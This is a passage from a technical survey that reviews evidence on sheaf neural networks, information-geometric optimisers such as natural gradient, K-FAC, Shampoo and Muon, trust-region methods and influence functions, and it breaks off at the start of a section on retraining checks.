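To choose the right sign for an edge, the small network has to determine whether the two nodes belong to the same class, which is close to the original task. Bodnar and colleagues' experiment on artificial data avoided this difficulty because every edge joined opposite classes. The model learned a negative map for every edge and separated the classes, while a version restricted to positive weights could not separate them. This confirms the theorem in a case where the same sign is right for every edge.

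They then tested the three versions of the model on nine real datasets, six of them strongly heterophilic. A sheaf model came first on five of the six. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last column shows results for a network that uses each node's own features but not the edges.

| Dataset | Nodes | Best sheaf version | Best rival | GCN | No graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 183 | 85.95 | 84.86 | 55.14 | 80.81 |
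| Wisconsin | 251 | 89.41 | 87.65 | 51.76 | 85.29 |
| Cornell | 183 | 86.49 | 85.68 | 60.54 | 81.89 |
| Film | 7,600 | 37.81 | 37.54 | 27.32 | 36.53 |
| Squirrel | 5,201 | 56.34 | 55.17 | 53.43 | 28.77 |
| Chameleon | 2,277 | 68.68 | 71.14 | 64.82 | 46.21 |

On Texas, the sheaf network beats the GCN by 31 percentage points, but the network that ignores the graph beats it by 26. The sheaf network leads its best rival by about one point, which is less than half a web page in a test set of about 37 pages. Bodnar and colleagues also took the rivals' scores from earlier papers.

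### Duplicates in the test data

A year later, *A critical look at the evaluation of GNNs under heterophily* (Platonov, Diskin and colleagues, 2023) examined these six datasets. In Squirrel and Chameleon, the nodes are Wikipedia articles and the task is to predict how much traffic each article gets. More than half the nodes are duplicates. In Squirrel, for instance, 48 nodes have the same monthly traffic and the same 15 neighbours. Copies appear in both the training and the test data, so a model can get the answer by recognising the neighbours.

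GraphSAGE, an older graph network, scored 75 per cent on the duplicate nodes in Chameleon and 46 per cent on the others. When Platonov and colleagues removed the duplicates from Chameleon and Squirrel, the ranking of models changed completely. The model that had led on Squirrel with 69 per cent fell to 36 per cent and tenth place.

The Texas, Wisconsin and Cornell datasets are so small that scores vary widely from one split of the data to another. Their classes are also badly unbalanced, and one class in Texas consists of a single web page.

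Platonov and colleagues did not retest Neural Sheaf Diffusion, so their paper doesn't show how much the model gained from the duplicates. But their criticism covers five of the six datasets in the table. On the sixth, Film, the sheaf model led by 0.27 points, while its score varied by more than a point between splits.

They also collected five larger heterophilic datasets and tested standard graph networks against eight designs made for heterophily. The standard networks took 13 of the 15 top-three places. The best of them usually kept a node's own features separate from the average of its neighbours', a simple change that also prevents averaging from erasing them. *Revealing the Pitfalls and Re-Evaluating the Advancement of Heterophilic Graph Learning* (2024) identifies another common fault in such comparisons, not tuning settings such as the learning rate.

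### Replacing the learned maps

Even if a sheaf network scores well, the learned sheaf may not be the reason. Hernandez Caralt, Gonzalez i Catala and colleagues (2026), in *On the Necessity of Learnable Sheaf Laplacians*, point out that normalisation and residual (skip) connections also reduce oversmoothing. They therefore tried a sheaf network whose restriction maps are all the identity. According to Liu (2026), in *Learned, Relied Upon, or Necessary?*, identity maps could replace the learned ones on all five of their benchmarks.

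Liu then ran a more detailed test on a newer sheaf network and the five datasets from Platonov and colleagues. Swapping in identity maps after training made the network much worse. On Minesweeper, where the network has to find the mines on a grid, the score fell by 0.371 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect result gives 1. This drop is not strong evidence for the sheaf, because a new network that Liu trained with one pair of maps per layer, shared by all edges, did better than the original.

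Retraining a network's other weights can compensate for a change in its maps. In a linear model with a map T and classifier weights w, the output is $w^{\top}Tx$. Replacing T with the identity changes the output, but retraining the classifier to have weights $T^{\top}w$ restores it exactly. Maps that differ from edge to edge are harder to compensate for in this way, so Liu also trained networks that reshuffled the maps among the edges at every step. On four of the five datasets, at least one of these simplified networks matched the full one.

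The exception was Roman-Empire, where the full network was 6.75 percentage points more accurate than the one with reshuffled maps and 3.91 points more accurate than a shared-map network with about the same number of parameters. The dataset's nodes are the words of a Wikipedia article, its edges join adjacent or grammatically related words, and the task is to predict each word's syntactic role. Platonov and colleagues had found that Roman-Empire is the only one of their five datasets in which neighbours' labels carry significant information about a node's own label. Edge-specific maps would plausibly help most there, but one dataset is weak evidence for a general rule.

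### The 2026 benchmark

All these tests use a single graph with some of its labels hidden. Applications such as chemistry need models that work on graphs that were not in their training data. *Benchmarking Sheaf Neural Networks for Inductive Tasks* (Fiorini, Coppola and Liò, August 2026) tested sheaf networks on 14 datasets for this task, including molecules, images converted to graphs and computer programs. Liò is also an author of *Neural Sheaf Diffusion* and of the identity-map study, so much of the scrutiny comes from within the field.

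Fiorini and colleagues first compared 18 sheaf designs, which combined two ways of weighting neighbours, three types of restriction map, and stalks of two, three or four dimensions. They trained each design with all six of a set of standard components of modern graph networks, with each component removed in turn, and with all six removed. These were residual connections, normalisation, dropout (randomly switching off entries during training), feed-forward layers, edge features and encodings of a node's position. This made 1,890 runs, excluding duplicates and a few models that exceeded the size limit. Since the datasets use different measures, they converted each result to a rank between 0 and 1 within its dataset.

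The choice among the 18 sheaf designs accounted for 21.1 per cent of the variance in these scores, and the choice of surrounding components for 26.7 per cent. Within the sheaf design, the type of restriction map mattered most (12.2 per cent), followed by the stalk dimension (8.5 per cent), while the weighting of neighbours hardly mattered (0.2 per cent). Unconstrained maps did best and orthogonal maps worst, although orthogonal maps had done best overall in the 2022 study. On all 14 datasets, performance fell when the residual connections were removed and improved when dropout was removed.

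Larger stalks improved scores on 13 datasets. The theory suggests that they work by carrying different neighbours' information separately, in which case the benefit should be greatest in graphs where nodes have many neighbours or information must travel far. Fiorini and colleagues found no such pattern. The gain from increasing the stalk dimension from two to four was practically uncorrelated with the size of the graphs (0.08) or the number of neighbours (−0.15), and was nearly the same on five datasets designed to require long-range information (0.234) as on the others (0.218). They conclude that larger stalks act as generic extra capacity, but note that with 13 datasets they could detect only a strong correlation.

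The two percentages of variance depend on which options the grid contained. The grid included the drastic option of removing all six components, but no equally drastic change to the sheaf, such as replacing its maps with identity maps. The 21.1 per cent therefore measures how much sheaf networks differ from one another, not the benefit of having a sheaf at all.

The second stage comes closer to answering that. Fiorini and colleagues trained the best designs in full, with five random starts, and compared them with published results for other networks trained the same way. The sheaf networks did worse than the strongest baseline on all 14 datasets, eight of which are shown in the table. GIN+ adds up the neighbours' vectors and feeds the sum to a small network, and GatedGCN+ learns a gate for each edge that controls how much information passes. The plus signs mean that both use the six standard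 components. Higher numbers are better except on ZINC, where the table gives the error.

| Dataset | Prediction for | Best sheaf network | GIN+ | GatedGCN+ | Strongest baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PATTERN | nodes | 86.84 | 86.84 | 87.03 | 87.20 |
| CLUSTER | nodes | 78.36 | 74.79 | 79.13 | 80.03 |
| PascalVOC-SP | nodes | 33.17 | 31.89 | 42.63 | 45.61 |
| COCO-SP | nodes | 30.04 | 24.83 | 38.02 | 39.60 |
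| CIFAR10 | whole graphs | 67.50 | 69.59 | 77.22 | 77.22 |
| Peptides-func | whole graphs | 63.76 | 70.59 | 70.06 | 72.61 |
| ogbg-molpcba | whole graphs | 23.62 | 27.03 | 29.81 | 29.81 |
| ZINC (error) | whole graphs | 0.088 | 0.065 | 0.077 | 0.057 |

The sheaf networks equalled or beat GIN+ on all four node-level datasets and lost to it on all ten graph-level ones. This fits their origin in node classification and suggests that treating edges differently helps with node-level tasks. But GatedGCN+ also treats edges differently, using a simple gate instead of a matrix, and it beat the sheaf networks on all 14 datasets. On PATTERN the sheaf networks came close to the top, but so did all the other models, which Fiorini and colleagues take as a sign that the dataset leaves little room for improvement.

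Their study has limits, most of which they state. The first stage used a single random start and shortened training, so its results support conclusions about general trends but not about individual designs. The baselines' scores come from earlier publications. Some combinations of components remain untested, and the borrowed training procedure allowed only one kind of normalisation. In the first stage, that normalisation reduced validation accuracy on ogbg-ppa, a dataset of protein networks, to at most 11 per cent, even though the models fitted their training data.

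Other sheaf designs may do better. *Sheaves Reloaded* (Fiorini et al., 2026) reports that a version for graphs with directed edges consistently outperformed many baselines on twelve benchmarks. The 1,890 runs did not include this version. The library by Borgi and colleagues should make such claims easier to check, because it implements 15 families of sheaf network as ordinary message passing and provides shared test procedures for more than 20 datasets.

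### Sheaves as descriptions of ordinary networks

A few researchers use sheaves to describe networks that have nothing to do with graph data. Here the graph is the network's own wiring.

The most abstract attempt is *Topos and Stacks of Deep Neural Networks* (2021). A topos is a category that behaves like the collection of all sheaves on a space and has its own internal logic. A stack resembles a sheaf, but its pieces need to match only up to a symmetry. The theory represents a network as an object in a topos and uses stacks to describe symmetries within its layers. The acknowledgements mention Xavier Giraud's experiments, which were meant to connect the theory with the behaviour of real networks. Such experiments are essential because the representation fits both good and bad networks.

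In *Neural Networks as Local-to-Global Computations*, Bosca and Ghrist (2026) represent an ordinary ReLU network as a graph, with a node for each intermediate result and an edge for each step of the calculation. The values at the two ends of an edge agree exactly when that step is correct, so for a fixed input, the only state in which every edge agrees is the one produced by the forward pass. They prove that for almost any network, under mild conditions, sheaf diffusion converges to this state from random starting values. Diffusion thus reproduces the forward pass, but it also carries information backwards, so if a user fixes the value of a hidden neuron, both earlier and later layers adjust to it.

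The same process can train a network without backpropagation, with each weight responding only to the values next to it. Bosca and Ghrist tried this on four artificial tasks with at most 30 neurons per hidden layer. The networks learned all four, but on a simple bowl-shaped function, their error after 100,000 steps was about twice that of ordinary gradient descent after 10,000 passes through the data. Bosca and Ghrist describe the framework's present value as "conceptual and diagnostic, not algorithmic".

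Their theory made one prediction that the experiments confirmed, that the learning rate for the weights should be inversely proportional to the number of training examples. This is not very surprising, because their method adds up the errors over all examples, whereas ordinary training averages them and so already divides by that number.

Seely (2025), in *Sheaf Cohomology of Linear Predictive Coding Networks*, obtained a more specific result for predictive coding, a training method that adjusts activations as well as weights. Each layer $h_i$ should match the prediction $W_i h_{i-1}$ from the layer before, and the method minimises the total squared error:

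$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \lVert h_i - W_i h_{i-1} \rVert^2$$

Each term is the disagreement along an edge with restriction maps $W_i$ and the identity, so letting the activations settle is sheaf diffusion. Sheaf cohomology, which measures what stops local pieces from fitting together, identifies the errors that no choice of activations can remove. In a network with feedback, some of these errors come from loops with inconsistent maps, like the triangle with three negative edges. The update to a weight matrix is the remaining error on its edge times the activation at its source, so learning stalls where errors collect on edges whose sources are inactive.

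Seely tested this on a chain of ten layers, each with two neurons and no activation function, that had to reproduce its input. Feedback connections rotated the signal by an angle θ on each trip around a loop. All the initial weight matrices were orthogonal, so their size could not explain any difference. After 1,000 training steps, only networks with θ below 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) had reached an error of 0.001. Seely notes that networks with some larger angles can train successfully at other learning rates. The experiment shows that contradictory loops can slow learning severely in a small linear network, and the cohomology shows where the updates vanish. However, multiplying the weight matrices around a loop and checking how far the product is from the identity would be enough to detect that the loop is contradictory.

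## Information geometry and optimisers

Information geometry entered deep learning through the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Every network needs an optimiser, so a better one would help far more people than a better design for graph data. In 1998 Shun-ichi Amari proposed the natural gradient, which multiplies the ordinary gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix. Some of the largest language models now train with Muon, an optimiser that some researchers group with methods derived from the natural gradient. It is not clear that the geometry of probability distributions explains why Muon works.

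### Distance between predictions

Gradient descent moves in the direction in which the loss falls most steeply per unit of distance, and the ordinary gradient measures that distance in the parameters themselves. This is an arbitrary choice, since a small change to a weight may transform the predictions or barely affect them. The natural gradient measures the distance between predictions instead. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average extra loss from predicting with one distribution when the outcomes follow another. For a small change δ in the parameters,

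$$D(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\theta+\delta}) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top F\,\delta, \qquad F = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log p_\theta(y|x)\; \nabla \log p_\theta(y|x)^\top\big]$$

F is the Fisher information matrix. The inputs x come from the data, but the outputs y are random draws from the model's own predictions, not the correct answers. The natural gradient follows from a trade-off between lowering the loss and keeping this distance small:

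$$\min_\delta\; \nabla L^\top \delta + \frac{1}{2\eta}\,\delta^\top F\,\delta \quad\Rightarrow\quad \delta = -\eta\, F^{-1}\nabla L$$

With the identity matrix in place of F, the same calculation gives ordinary gradient descent.

Suppose a model predicts that a coin will land heads with probability 0.9, but it lands heads on only half its tosses. One programmer stores the probability p as the parameter, and another stores its logit, log(p/(1 − p)), as most classifiers do. The derivative of the loss with respect to the stored parameter is (p − 0.5)/(p(1 − p)) = 4.44 for the first programmer and p − 0.5 = 0.4 for the second. A small change in the logit changes p by p(1 − p) = 0.09 times as much. The table gives the resulting change in p per unit of learning rate.

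| Stored parameter | Gradient | Fisher information | Change in p, ordinary gradient | Change in p, natural gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 4.44 | 11.11 | −4.44 | −0.4 |
| Logit | 0.4 | 0.09 | −0.036 | −0.4 |

The ordinary gradient moves the first programmer's prediction more than 100 times as fast as the second's, although both have the same model and data. The natural gradient changes both predictions by the same amount, but exactly so only for tiny steps. With a learning rate of 0.01, both predictions fall to about 0.896. With a learning rate of 1, the first programmer's prediction falls to exactly 0.5, while the second's overshoots to about 0.10.

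The natural gradient isn't always the fastest. *Convergence Properties of Natural Gradient Descent for Minimizing KL Divergence* (Datar and Ay, 2025) compares it with the ordinary gradient in the limit of tiny steps. For a fair coin, its results imply that the loss eventually shrinks like $e^{-8t}$ with the ordinary gradient on the probability of heads, like $e^{-2t}$ with the natural gradient and like $e^{-t/2}$ with the ordinary gradient on the logit. The natural gradient's advantage appears with steps of finite size. When a distribution has several outcomes with unequal probabilities, the loss curves more sharply in some directions than in others. The learning rate has to be small enough for the sharpest direction, so the ordinary gradient is slow in the rest. The natural gradient avoids this by evening out the curvature.

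Amari also showed that, in the long run, the natural gradient learns as much from each example as any method can. James Martens, in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014), found that ordinary stochastic gradient descent reaches the same long-run speed if one averages the parameters over the steps. The natural gradient may still make faster progress from a poor starting point when the number of steps is limited.

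### K-FAC

The Fisher matrix has a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with a billion parameters, it has 10¹⁸ entries, which would fill about four million terabytes. The computation needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of parameters.

Martens and Grosse (2015), in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, made the calculation affordable with two approximations, and called the method K-FAC. It ignores all interactions between layers, which leaves one block of the matrix per layer. It then simplifies each block. For a single example, the gradient of a layer's weights is the product of two vectors, the incoming activation a and the error signal s that backpropagation delivers to the layer's output. An entry of the Fisher block is therefore an average of the form $a_i a_j s_k s_l$. K-FAC replaces this average of products by a product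 of averages, which would be exact if activations and error signals were statistically independent. With A as the average of $aa^\top$, S as the average of $ss^\top$ and G as the gradient, the update is

$$\Delta W = -\eta\, S^{-1} G\, A^{-1}$$

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full block has a trillion entries, while A and S together have two million. Martens and Grosse reported that each update took several times as much computation as a plain gradient, but made so much more progress that training could finish sooner overall.

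Later researchers have tried to recover what K-FAC discards. In *Layerwise LQR for Geometry-Aware Optimization of Deep Networks*, Dufort-Labbé, Bacon and colleagues (2026) rewrote the exact step as a control problem that treats the layers as successive moments in time. Solving this problem exactly still takes too much computation for large networks, so they keep matrices of the K-FAC shape but choose them to do well on the exact problem, which includes interactions between layers. This improved training on the ImageNet photographs and on a small translation task, with a modest increase in running time.

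### Does the Fisher matrix deserve the credit?

Adam, the standard optimiser for language models (usually in a variant called AdamW), is only loosely connected to the Fisher matrix. It divides each entry of the gradient by the square root of a running average of that entry's square. Its designers described this average as an approximation to the diagonal of the Fisher matrix. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) disputes this, because the average uses gradients for the correct answers rather than for answers drawn from the model's predictions. The resulting matrix is called the empirical Fisher.

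In the coin example, with the logit as the parameter, the gradient is −0.1 for heads and 0.9 for tails. Half the actual tosses are heads, so the average squared gradient is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.41, while the true Fisher information is 0.09. Using the average squared gradient in place of the Fisher information shrinks the step in the logit from 4.44 to 0.98. The two quantities are equal only when the model predicts the actual frequency of heads, and both are then 0.25.

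In regression, the empirical Fisher weights each example by its squared error, so it vanishes as a network approaches a perfect fit to its data, even though the loss surface still curves. The true Fisher matrix approaches the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, in the same limit. Kunstner and colleagues tested both on small linear models. On Boston house prices, steps computed with the empirical Fisher at times pointed almost opposite to the natural gradient, though on one classification dataset it was a good substitute. They suggest that the empirical Fisher helps in practice because it measures how noisy gradients are from one batch of examples to the next, and dividing by their average square shortens the steps in the noisiest directions. They note that this explanation has had little study.

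K-FAC, which uses the true Fisher matrix, should have been the better case for the geometry. Benzing (2022), in *Gradient Descent on Neurons and its Link to Approximate Second-Order Optimization*, compared it with exact natural gradients, which are affordable when the matrix comes from a small batch of data. On Fashion-MNIST, with each method tuned separately, K-FAC reached a training loss 10 to 20 times lower. An approximation should not beat the thing it approximates, so Benzing looked for an innocent explanation:

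- K-FAC averages its matrices over many batches and so draws on more data. But it still won when Benzing limited it to the same batch as the exact method, and when the exact method got larger batches.
- On a training set of only 1,000 images, Benzing could compute the gradient, the Fisher matrix and its inverse without any approximation. The exact natural gradient now beat ordinary gradient descent, but K-FAC beat both.
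- Ignoring the interactions between layers might help by accident. But K-FAC also won in a network with a single layer, where there are no such interactions.

The cause was damping, a small constant λ that practitioners add to the diagonal of a matrix before inverting it. Without damping, directions that hardly affect the predictions would get enormous steps. In theory, λ should be added to the whole Fisher block, but K-FAC adds separate constants to A and S. When Benzing used the theoretically correct version, K-FAC did no better than gradient descent with momentum, which adds a running average of past gradients.

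Heavy damping of S makes it resemble a multiple of the identity matrix, and the update then becomes roughly $G A^{-1}$. Benzing derived this formula from a different aim, to find the weight change that moves a layer's outputs in the direction of their own gradient:

$$\min_{\Delta W}\; \lVert \Delta W X - \eta E \rVert^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2} \lVert \Delta W \rVert^2$$

The columns of X are the layer's inputs, one for each example, and the columns of E are the desired directions of change in its outputs. The solution uses the matrix A but not S, and A depends only on the activations, not on the predicted probabilities or the loss. The resulting optimiser, FOOF, usually matched or beat K-FAC and ran about 1.5 times as fast. K-FAC was slightly better in one setting, which used autoencoders (networks that learn to reproduce their input).

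Benzing worked with small image networks and tuned for training loss, so we can infer little about language models from the experiments. But the basic finding has held up elsewhere. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) describes work by Zhang and others in which K-FAC converged faster than both Newton's method and the natural gradient on two simple learning problems, and stayed stable where they diverged. K-FAC's success is therefore poor evidence for the natural gradient. Information geometry did lead Martens and Grosse to a useful algorithm, but the algorithm is apparently useful because one of its two factors is valuable for another reason.

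### From Shampoo to Muon

Shampoo, from 2018, also multiplies the gradient by one matrix on each side, but it builds both from the gradient itself. L is a running average of $GG^\top$, R is a running average of $G^\top G$, and the update is

$$\Delta W = -\eta\, L^{-1/4}\, G\, R^{-1/4}$$

Shampoo's connection to information geometry came afterwards. *Do Pretraining Optimizer Gains Transfer to KL Distillation?* (2026) describes Shampoo as a computationally practical version of AdaGrad, an earlier optimiser whose full form keeps a matrix with a row for every parameter. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) note that one can also interpret Shampoo as an approximation to the empirical Fisher. Under that interpretation, the objections of Kunstner and colleagues also apply to Shampoo.

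SOAP combines Shampoo with Adam. Adam treats each weight separately, so its behaviour depends on the choice of axes. SOAP rotates the gradient onto axes where its rows and columns are roughly uncorrelated, runs Adam there, and rotates the resulting update back.

Muon does without L and R. It keeps a running average M of the gradients and splits it into a rotation, a set of stretches and another rotation, $M = U\Sigma V^\top$. It then sets every stretch to 1, so the update is $-\eta\,UV^\top$. In practice it approximates this product with repeated matrix multiplications, which suit graphics processors. Without its running averages, Shampoo gives exactly the same update:

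$$(GG^\top)^{-1/4}\, G\, (G^\top G)^{-1/4} = UV^\top$$

Take a layer with two inputs, two outputs and this gradient:

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

A gradient matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) stretches vectors along (1, 1) by a factor of 4 and vectors along (1, −1) by a factor of 2. Muon makes both factors 1, which gives the identity matrix. Without its running averages, Adam keeps only the sign of each entry, which gives a 2×2 matrix of ones. That matrix stretches (1, 1) by 2 and sends (1, −1) to zero, so Adam's update drops the weaker direction, while Muon's weights both equally.

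### Steepest descent under a matrix norm

This description of Muon does not involve probabilities. In *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (2024), Bernstein and Newhouse argue that Adam and Shampoo are not approximate second-order methods. With the averages switched off, each is steepest descent, which uses the same trade-off between loss and distance that yields the natural gradient, but with a simpler measure of distance. The table lists the measures of distance.

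| Size of a step | Direction of the update | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the parameter vector | $-G$ | Gradient descent |
| Largest single entry | $-\mathrm{sign}(G)$ | Adam, without averages |
| Largest stretch of any input (the spectral norm) | $-UV^\top$ | Shampoo, without averages, and Muon |
| Change in the predictions | $-F^{-1}\nabla L$ | Natural gradient |

The spectral norm suits a weight matrix because it limits how far an update can move the layer's output for any input of a given length. According to Qiu and colleagues, Muon's designers used this insight about Shampoo and computed $UV^\top$ directly. They thus started from a norm on matrices rather than the Fisher matrix.

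FOOF fits into the same scheme. Expanding the square in its objective shows that it measures a step by how much the layer's outputs change on actual data, whereas Muon measures it by the change on the worst possible input. Both control the change in a layer's own output, which takes less computation to calculate than the change in the final predictions. Measuring distance at the layer's output may also be more useful for training, but nobody has derived that from first principles.

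If the Fisher matrix were what made K-FAC work, a more exact version should do better, but Benzing found that it did worse. If $UV^\top$ is what makes Muon work, computing it more exactly should help, or at least do no harm. In the NVIDIA study *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) replaced Muon's approximation with an exact calculation in a language model of 30 billion parameters, and the loss was slightly lower.

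The norm account is also incomplete, because it leaves out the running averages that Adam and Shampoo use in practice. Khona and colleagues found that KL-SOAP, a version of SOAP that keeps such averages, also slightly outperformed Muon. KL-SOAP uses KL divergence to estimate how the entries of the gradient vary together. This applies a tool from information geometry, though to distributions of gradients rather than of predictions.

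### Speed-ups under fair tuning

Inventors of new optimisers often claim that their methods train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, traced much of the claimed speedup to weak baselines. Many researchers had copied AdamW's settings from GPT-3 for their comparisons, and improving the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model of 100 million parameters.

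They then tuned AdamW and ten other optimisers with equal care, on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. The best optimisers, Muon and SOAP among them, all multiplied the gradient by matrices instead of scaling each entry separately. To reach the same loss as these, AdamW needed 1.4 times as much text on the smallest models but only 1.1 times as much on the largest. Muon did best when text was limited, but SOAP overtook it at about eight times the usual amount of text per parameter. Comparisons partway through training were unreliable because the loss curves could cross as the learning rate fell.

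Qiu and colleagues disagree that the speed-up shrinks as models grow. They found a steady speed-up of about 1.4 for Muon, SOAP and Shampoo on models of 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, provided that the learning rate and weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights) were scaled correctly as the network grew. With the wrong scaling, the advantage quickly vanished. They also explain that such comparisons are delicate because the loss of a language model falls so slowly with computation that a 2 per cent difference in loss can correspond to a 40 per cent difference in computation. A slightly bad learning rate is therefore enough to create or hide a speed-up of 1.4 over AdamW. The studies also used different amounts of text. Wen and colleagues' figure of 1.1 comes from models trained on far more than the compute-optimal amount. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) cites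 a higher estimate, from a study that found Muon up to twice as efficient.

Shampoo's record is mixed. *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026) reports tuned results for a model of 124 million parameters, with losses of 3.370 for AdamW, 3.379 for Shampoo and 3.305 for SOAP. SOAP's loss is 1.9 per cent lower than AdamW's, which is consistent with a speed-up of about 1.4 times. Shampoo did slightly worse than AdamW, but this test left out grafting, a common addition that takes the size of each step from another optimiser such as Adam. The rotation seems to help mainly when Adam runs in the rotated coordinates.

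Khona and colleagues trained two much larger models, one with 30 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens (words and parts of words) and the other with 72 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens. For the larger model, Muon used batches twice the size of AdamW's. The table gives average test scores in per cent.

| Test | 30 billion, Muon | 30 billion, AdamW | 72 billion, Muon | 72 billion, AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
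| General knowledge (MMLU) | 73.71 | 73.38 | 74.89 | 74.59 |
| Coding | 62.23 | 62.22 | 63.48 | 58.97 |
| Mathematics | 82.52 | 79.65 | 80.79 | 84.04 |
| Common sense | 82.38 | 81.89 | 83.31 | 82.66 |

Most of these differences are small, and AdamW did clearly better in one case. The stronger result is that Muon and SOAP kept working well with batches of up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW deteriorated. Large batches are useful because they let a company spread training over more processors. Khona and colleagues suspect that Adam's averages become badly calibrated when large batches reduce the noise in the gradient. They did not test this explanation, which would fit the idea that Adam adapts to noise rather than to curvature.

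Instead of tuning each optimiser separately at this scale, they gave Muon and SOAP updates of the same average size as AdamW's, a rule that Qiu and colleagues consider incorrect for networks of different widths. SOAP's standard code recalculated its axes only every ten steps or so and left out the latest gradient. In a model of 621 million parameters, this caused oscillations that died away, but in one of 8 billion it ruined training. Updating the axes at every step, with the latest gradient included, solved the problem.

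Muon is nevertheless used in production. Wen and colleagues named Kimi K2, which was trained with a variant of Muon, as the notable exception to AdamW's dominance in 2025. In the model card for its V4 series, DeepSeek lists Muon among the main innovations, citing faster convergence and more stable training. These are engineering reasons, and they are not evidence for either account of the mathematics. Simon and colleagues count theoretically motivated optimisers among the practical benefits of theory. That seems fair for Muon, but the theory behind it is mostly about matrix norms, and Amari's geometry contributed at most indirectly.

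### Trust regions in reinforcement learning

The Fisher matrix has a more direct role in reinforcement learning, where a network called a policy outputs probabilities for possible actions and learns from the results of those it takes. If an update changes the policy too much, the results already collected no longer reflect how it behaves. Trust-region policy optimisation, which John Schulman and others introduced in 2015, therefore limits the KL divergence between the old policy and the new one. For small steps, the limit is $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top F\delta \le \varepsilon$, and the best step within it is the natural gradient with a particular length:

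$$\delta = -\sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon}{\nabla L^\top F^{-1} \nabla L}}\;\, F^{-1}\nabla L$$

For the coin, a limit of ε = 0.01 cuts the change in p from 0.4 to about 0.04. A distance between predictions is the right measure here because the aim is to limit the change in behaviour. However, the method's popular successor, proximal policy optimisation, doesn't use the Fisher matrix. Instead, it removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set percentage.

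Jukić and Titov (2026), in *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization*, apply the full geometry to language models. A model learns to imitate the predictions it makes when it can see a worked solution. This tends to make it overconfident, because the solution justifies a certainty that the model cannot reach without it. Jukić and Titov penalise the squared Rao distance between the model's current predictions p and those of a recent copy, q:

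$$d(p, q) = 2\arccos \sum_i \sqrt{p_i q_i}$$

For a choice between two words, raising a probability from 0.5 to 0.59 covers a distance of 0.18, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 covers 0.44, because the second change nearly eliminates the alternative. They also changed the loss so that words the model considers very unlikely have little influence, and used K-FAC for the updates because the full Fisher matrix is infeasible to compute at this scale.

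Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 51.9 to 60.5 per cent with an 8-billion-parameter model. The best competing method reached 54.8 per cent, and imitation with the usual KL loss reduced accuracy to 43.8 per cent. Training took 10 per cent longer and needed 21 per cent more memory than the standard procedure. Accuracy also improved at four other sizes, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The loss, the penalty and the optimiser all changed together in this comparison, so their separate contributions are unknown. Ordinary KL divergence would be a natural control for the penalty, as it is almost proportional to the squared Rao distance when the two sets of predictions are close. FOOF would be a natural control for the optimiser, because Benzing's results make it doubtful that K-FAC's benefits come from following the natural gradient.

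## Fisher information in the analysis of trained networks

Researchers also use K-FAC after training, to estimate which training examples are responsible for a particular behaviour of a model. They can check such an estimate directly by removing the examples, retraining the model and seeing whether its behaviour changes as predicted. They have no comparable check for an optimiser, because nobody knows the ideal update.

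### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a trained model would differ if one training example had been missing. It comes from robust statistics, where it measures how far a single observation can shift an estimate. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, derive it for networks. Suppose training has found the weights that minimise the average loss over N examples. Giving one example z slightly less importance shifts this minimum a little, and extrapolating the shift until z has no importance at all gives

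$$\Delta\theta \approx \frac{1}{N} H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

where H, the Hessian, holds the second derivatives of the average loss. The loss on a query q, such as a test question, then changes by 1/N times

$$I(q, z) = \nabla L(q)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

If this number is positive, removing z would raise the loss on q, so z was helpful. For example, a model trained with half the squared error as its loss to predict a single number for the data 1, 2, 3 and 10 learns the mean, 4. Here H is 1 and the gradient for the last example is 4 − 10 = −6, so the formula predicts that removing that example lowers the mean by 1.5. The mean actually falls by 2, but with thousands of examples the error would be negligible.

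The inverse Hessian accounts for how strongly the rest of the data constrains the weights. Where the loss curves steeply, the constraint is strong and one example can hardly move the weights. Suppose the curvature is 10 along one weight and 0.1 along another, and the query's gradient is (1, 1). Example A has gradient (2, 0) and example B has gradient (0, 1). Without the inverse Hessian, A scores 2 and B scores 1, but including it changes the scores to 0.2 for A and 10 for B.

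A network's Hessian is far too large to invert and often has zero or negative eigenvalues, so researchers usually replace it with the Fisher matrix and compress that with K-FAC. The Fisher matrix has no negative eigenvalues and nearly equals the Hessian once the model fits its training data. K-FAC assumes that activations and error signals are independent, which can distort its estimates. If an activation is 2 and its error signal is 1 for half the examples, and both are 0 for the rest, the average squared gradient is 2, but K-FAC multiplies the average squared activation by the average squared error signal and gets 2 × 0.5 = 1. Eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC, or EK-FAC, keeps K-FAC's axes but measures the average squared gradient along each of them directly.

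In 2023 Roger Grosse, one of K-FAC's inventors, and colleagues used EK-FAC to apply influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. According to *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), Grosse's team inspected the results by hand and found that surface features of a text mattered more than its meaning, although more abstract connections appeared in larger models. Such inspection can make a ranking look plausible, but testing whether the highly ranked texts were needed requires retraining the model without them.

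### Estimates against retraining

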